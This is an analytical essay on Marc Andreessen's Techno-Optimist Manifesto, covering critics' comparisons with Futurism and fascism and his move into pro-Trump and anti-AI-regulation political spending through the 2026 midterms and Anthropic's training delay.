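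Marinetti founded a Futurist political party in 1918. It merged into Mussolini's movement a year later, and he co-wrote that movement's first manifesto. In 1920 he walked out of a Fascist congress because he considered the party's growing attachment to existing institutions "reactionary". He later reconciled with the regime and supported it until his death in 1944.

Critics disagree about how much of this was already present in 1909. Marjorie Perloff, interviewed in The Kenyon Review's *Futurism Revisited* (2013), separates a utopian first phase, when several Futurists were socialists, from a phase after the First World War that was very close to Fascism, but she sees no way to make the passage on war "palatable". The art critic Hal Foster, in the London Review of Books, ties Futurism more closely to Fascism. He points out that the Futurists railed against parliamentary democracy and wanted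 to harden human beings into something like machines, and he concludes that "the futurist subject is the fascist subject". Mussolini's movement did not yet exist in 1909, which supports Perloff's division. But Andreessen named Marinetti among his patron saints in 2023, when Marinetti's later career was public knowledge.

Two days after the manifesto appeared, the blogger Joey deVilla also compared it with the Futurist manifesto, in Global Nerdy's *The ugly manifesto behind the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, and suggested replacing "optimist" in the title with "fascist". He found that Futurism matched eight of the fascist traits listed by the novelist Umberto Eco. But he didn't apply the list to Andreessen's text, and his case for calling it fascist rests mostly on one paragraph borrowed from the Futurists and on both texts' use of short declarations.

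In his *New York Times* column of 26 October 2023, Ezra Klein called the manifesto's creed "reactionary futurism", a criticism that does not depend on Marinetti. New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) excerpts the column at length. By "futurist" Klein means someone who imagines a bright future, and he thinks Andreessen combines that with a reactionary's gloom about society today. Klein wrote that Andreessen "yearns for a kind of person, not just a kind of technology". He used this to explain why Andreessen mourns the nuclear plants that America never built but ignores the enormous progress in solar, wind and battery power, perhaps because public policy helped to deliver it and that would make officials the heroes. Klein also granted that parts of the left have a poor relationship with individual achievement. He expected Andreessen's contempt to turn people against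 growth, which would make the creed "accelerationist in affect" but the reverse in practice.

### Testing the fit

Other passages in the manifesto support Ganz's concept besides the Marinetti quotation. Andreessen writes that "We are not victims, we are conquerors" and calls humanity "the apex predator". He thinks people properly glorified technology for hundreds of years "until recently", which is a story of decline. His final enemy is Nietzsche's Last Man, a contented creature who wants comfort and avoids risk. The passage he reproduces attacks equality as well as laziness, with the complaint that "Everyone wants the same; everyone is the same".

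Andreessen takes the term "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a philosopher of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" movement. Chicago Booth's podcast *Capitalisn't* brought up the connection in an episode on whether Silicon Valley is turning fascist. But Andreessen seems to have borrowed the phrase without Land's philosophy. He insists that the machine "works for us", whereas Land is known for welcoming the prospect that it will not.

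Other lines in the manifesto don't fit the concept, and some contradict Herf's definition. The thinkers Herf studied rejected the Enlightenment, while Andreessen says he believes in "enlightenment values of free discourse". He writes that strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", and he lists authoritarianism among his enemies. He says technology "doesn't care about your ethnicity, race, religion, national origin, gender", and that anyone with a cheap laptop can contribute. About twenty of his 56 patron saints are economists, most of them free-market liberals such as Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Milton Friedman, and several more are scientists, including Richard Feynman and Ada Lovelace.

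Support for free-market economics does not rule out sympathy for fascism. Ludwig von Mises, another of the manifesto's patron saints, wrote in 1927 that Fascism had "for the moment, saved European civilization", although he added that it was an emergency makeshift and that it would be a fatal error to see it as anything more. Ganz quoted the passage in his first essay on Thiel to show that a libertarian could come to terms with a dictator. The passage shows that some did, but it is little evidence that Andreessen would.

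The biggest mismatch concerns the market. Herf's Germans saw the market as abstract and alien, and thought the state would master it. Andreessen reverses this, arguing that the central planner is the one "abstracted away from both the buyer and the seller" and accusing the ivory tower of "abstract theories". He keeps something like Postone's contrast between the solid and the abstract, but casts experts and officials as the villains. Blaming them is much less sinister than blaming Jews, since people aren't born experts. Henry Farrell's description in Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* suits the manifesto better than Herf's. He says the Valley's cult of progress turns Hayek's "religion of the engineers" around, worshipping markets and AI instead of the state.

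On this evidence, "fascist" is the wrong word for the manifesto, which has no supreme leader and no call to crush opponents by force. Ganz had grown more careful by "Blood and the Machine", where he predicted only "something like fascism". He has since used Herf's term more widely, writing in *If Trump Could Make John Wayne the Head of Homeland Security* (2025) that it fits both Donald Trump and his Silicon Valley supporters "to a T". Jacobin's *Elon Musk Represents the Right's New Reactionary Modernism* (2026) applies it to Musk. A defender of Ganz could say that Andreessen's professions of liberalism should not count for much because anyone can make them. That may be true, but the case would then have to rest on his conduct.

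### "Right-wing progressives"

The conservative essayist N. S. Lyons, whose real name is Nathan Levine according to China Heritage's *Ready Player One*, thought the critics had got the manifesto backwards. In The Upheaval's *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, published a few months after the manifesto, he separates two questions that people usually treat as one: whether to favour equality or hierarchy, which divides left from right, and whether to look to the future or the past, which divides progressives from conservatives. Andreessen favours hierarchy, at least of talent, and adores the future, so Lyons calls him a right-wing progressive. A reactionary, by contrast, believes the most important things were better long ago and wants to restore them.

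Lyons himself criticises the manifesto, pointing out that comfort produces the Last Man, whom Andreessen proposes to defeat with unlimited comfort. He also thinks Andreessen is wrong to blame central planning on people who resist progress, because the worst central planners in history idolised it.

Lyons's objection works against the everyday sense of "reactionary" but less well against Herf's. According to Herf, the reactionary modernists turned the German right away from "backward-looking pastoralism" and towards a new order, so they were looking forward too. But they did it for the nation and its soul, and Andreessen shows little interest in either. Of the two labels, Lyons's describes the manifesto more accurately.

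On AI he has the same difficulty as Ganz. He calls the beliefs of effective altruists and effective accelerationists "nearly identical" and their quarrel "intramural", because both claim to reason their way to progress on behalf of trillions of future people. They do argue alike, but they still disagree about something important, since effective altruists think advanced AI may well kill everyone and effective accelerationists do not.

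Lyons comes closest to Ganz on democracy. His right-wing progressive will support free markets if they bring the most progress, an enlightened authoritarian if that works better, and a king if need be. Andreessen never says this in the manifesto, but he does say that everything good is downstream of growth. Anyone who means that literally has to value democracy for the growth it delivers and question its value when growth slows.

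## Andreessen's politics after the manifesto

In the manifesto, Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, "not a political philosophy", and says its followers may be on the left or the right. Ganz had interpreted the politics of Andreessen's circle as a class defending its power. Andreessen's own description soon looked doubtful, because within nine months of the manifesto his firm had entered electoral politics and he had endorsed Donald Trump.

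### From "one issue voters" to Trump

On 14 December 2023, a16z announced that it would support political candidates for the first time. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone who favoured "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He asked for AI laws that govern how systems behave without "regulating math, FLOPs" or research methods. FLOPs are the calculations used to train a model, and President Biden's executive order that October had required developers to report training runs above a set number of them. Horowitz also wanted clear rules for cryptocurrency, in which a16z was a large investor, and lighter rules for medicine.

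This is a political programme in the ordinary sense, though not yet a partisan one. A week later, an article at Tech Policy Press described it more harshly as a project to keep venture gains almost untaxed and venture portfolios almost unregulated.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech", their name for startups, and said their firm stayed out of every other political fight. Eleven days later they endorsed Trump on their podcast. They objected to Biden's AI order, to the campaign against cryptocurrency by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and to Biden's proposal to tax the very rich on unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets they have not sold. Such a tax would fall heavily on venture investors, who hold much of their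 wealth in private company shares that they can't easily sell.

Trump's platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and he did so on his first day in office. Horowitz thought Trump had the simpler and better view, which was that AI is very scary but it would be worse if China won. He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. The comparison is unfair because the order required reports and safety tests but didn't outlaw any model.

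Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), was more struck by how long the two men spent discussing who would meet them. Biden had not met them, and the head of the SEC had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Trump gave them a three-hour dinner at his golf club. Masnick concludes that their real complaint was never about policy, which goes too far, because an investor who can't get a meeting with a regulator has little chance of changing the regulator's mind. But Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary had all met them, so they were hardly shut out.

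The endorsement was a change for Andreessen, who had mostly supported Democrats for president. The Free Press, which interviewed him about it, lists his support for Bill Clinton in 1996, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama in 2008 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. The list omits 2012, when he backed the Republican Mitt Romney. In 2024 he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election if they don't coordinate with the candidate. He said the Biden administration had "seething contempt" for his industry.

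### The broken bargain

Andreessen gave Ross Douthat a longer history in an interview that *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* dates to 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration. He described an unwritten bargain in which founders made fortunes, voted for Democrats and eventually gave much of the money away, and politicians and the press admired them in return. In his telling, the Democrats broke it, and so did the young employees who left university as radicals and turned on their own companies.

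Andreessen traced the change to "a coalition of economic radicals" and the rise of Bernie Sanders. A blogger who posted an excerpt from *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* replied that Andreessen had evidently never met a radical Marxist, since Sanders mainly wants universal healthcare and well-enforced antitrust rules. Gurri (2025), in *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor*, argues instead that the oligarchs turned on the system that had made them. This criticism is easy to make of Andreessen, because he helped write Mosaic at a publicly funded computing centre.

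The interview is some of the best evidence for Ganz's argument. In mid-2023, in "Blood and the Machine" at Unpopular Front, Ganz wrote that technology owners wanted to reassert control of their businesses and "break the power of employees" they saw as woke. He was inferring that motive, mostly from Musk's conduct. A year and a half later, Andreessen volunteered in the interview that rebellious employees had helped push him to the right.

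Ganz's idea of bossism fits Andreessen's account poorly in other respects. Bossism is about being obeyed, but the bargain Andreessen describes is mainly about being admired, and a man with complete control of his company can still mind that newspapers despise him. The reasons Andreessen gave in July 2024 for voting for Trump also concerned Washington rather than the workplace. He blames his change of party on employees who he says had been turning radical since early in the 2010s, which makes it odd that he endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016. He could answer that the damage took years to sink in, but he may also have given the employees more importance in hindsight.

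### Workers, friends or money

In *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story*, Schneider makes an argument close to Ganz's but without the theory of a natural elite. During Trump's first term, engineers were scarce enough to refuse work on weapons and immigration enforcement. Some walked out and some joined unions, and the new profession of trust and safety limited what platforms would do for profit. Executives responded by closing the open meetings and chat channels where staff had organised. Schneider thinks they turned right for the same reason business elites always have, to get more power over their workers.

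If Schneider is right, the owners who faced the most organised staff should have moved furthest right, and they should welcome any technology that makes staff easier to replace. Andreessen does welcome it. Common Dreams reported him arguing on a podcast that AI is superior to human workers, in the same week that Meta, on whose board he sits, cut 8,000 jobs. But anyone with so much money in AI would probably say that. A harder problem for Schneider is that other technology bosses hired from the same workforce and did not turn right. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, supported Kamala Harris in 2024.

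Adrian Daub, a Stanford literary scholar who writes about Silicon Valley, attributes the shift to the radicalisation of a few billionaires. This explanation is consistent with Hoffman's case, because it predicts that a man's politics will follow those of his social circle and that most of the industry's politics will not change. Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* describes a mechanism, a network of private chats that began early in the Covid-19 pandemic, revolved mainly around Andreessen and his circle, and "fueled a new alliance of tech and the US right". Henry Farrell described something similar in an essay for Programmable Mutter, finished before the endorsement. In his view, Silicon Valley thinking had "gotten drunk on its own business model", with wild premises feeding wilder assertions.

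The chats included some disagreement. In one of the largest, the Democratic billionaire Mark Cuban argued with conservatives about affirmative action. Daub's account also does little to explain what the billionaires were angry about when they joined. Trouble with employees may be part of the answer, so Ganz and Daub could both be right.

Financial interest is the explanation of Andreessen's politics that needs the fewest assumptions. If it is right, he will support whoever offers low taxes on venture gains and light regulation of the things he invests in, and he will change sides when the offer changes. An essay in The Argument rejects this explanation for the tech right in general, but concedes that it seems to fit Andreessen and Horowitz.

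### When Trump restricted AI

In June 2026, the Trump administration made the AI company Anthropic switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies told Politico this improvised regime did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Many people in the industry had donated to Trump because he promised to leave AI alone, and now they were asking for formal rules.

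Masnick wrote at Techdirt that Andreessen and Horowitz had been silent, though public silence does not prove consent. Meta was reportedly the only leading American developer still refusing to let the government vet its models in advance, and Andreessen may have had a say in that as a Meta director.

Even so, the episode is awkward for a "one issue" voter. It is less awkward for an investor, since the restrictions affected two giant companies rather than the startups that a16z mostly funds, and Trump had been generous to the cryptocurrency business. The silence is hardest to reconcile with the manifesto's charge of murder against those who slow AI down. By that standard, it is far worse for a president to switch off two of the best models in the world than to ask for reports.

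### Leading the Future

By then Andreessen was spending much larger sums on congressional politics. He and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The donors want one federal law that overrides state rules on AI. The money was meant to block those rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, which gives some support to the firm's claim to be non-partisan, at least in Congress.

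The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC with a16z among its main donors, which had spent heavily against a few critics of the industry and frightened the rest of Congress. The policy writer Anton Leicht explained in the spring of 2026 why the approach was not working for AI. His *Failing the Future* says that Leading the Future picked a bad first target in Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's fairly moderate AI safety law. Bores used the attacks to raise his profile, and donors gave money to defend him. Other politicians could conclude that a fight with the accelerationists brings free publicity.

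Leicht, who wants a moderate accelerationism to survive, judged that accelerationists were "losing ground". Although their allies held the presidency and both houses of Congress, they had not won a ban on state AI laws, and their opponents had not won serious federal regulation. He also thought that stalling would hurt accelerationists later, because people who spend years denying that any law is needed do not get to shape the one that eventually passes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

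In the midterm elections of November 2026, Leading the Future made its biggest bet on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) calls this the only competitive race the network entered. Gage counts two more, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, which the network also lost. It finished with more than $20 million unspent. Hashim wrote that the industry's groups did badly while those favouring safety rules "won big", so members of Congress would be less afraid of the industry. He expects a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing early in 2027, although Trump would still have to sign it.

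Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First, an opposing group, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates what the results show about voters' views on AI. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than who paid for the advertisements. Gage also reports that groups wanting more regulation outspent the industry's network, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

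Votes on data centres are better evidence, because the public was voting directly on a question about the industry. The industry lost 40 of 41 local measures. Most of those voters were probably thinking about land, water and electricity bills rather than existential risk, but the votes show how little Trump's coalition had settled. Douthat had noticed the problem early in 2025, after interviewing both Andreessen and the populist Steve Bannon. He wrote in The Japan Times (2025) that Trump's supporters agreed on the executive orders of the time, but that the tension between technology and populism might be one of the deepest among them.

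### Anthropic's delay

Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, traced the campaign spending to political divisions among the AI companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, putting it on the opposite side from Andreessen and Brockman.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with much of what Andreessen says about the benefits of AI. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm delay can do. Yet he concludes that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

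On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had itself delayed training its next model, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company put off the training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

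In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, which is also Andreessen's great fear. He instead proposes laws to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

Andreessen's theory of "bootleggers", who support regulation because it hurts their competitors, could explain why a leading company wants such laws. It explains less well why the company would hold back its own model while its competitors carry on. Holding back may still benefit the company, since Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. But OpenAI competes for the same recruits and customers, and its president, Brockman, funded the other side. Brockman and Amodei hold similar economic positions as leaders of major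 AI companies, so neither class nor financial interest is enough to explain why they disagree about slowing AI down.
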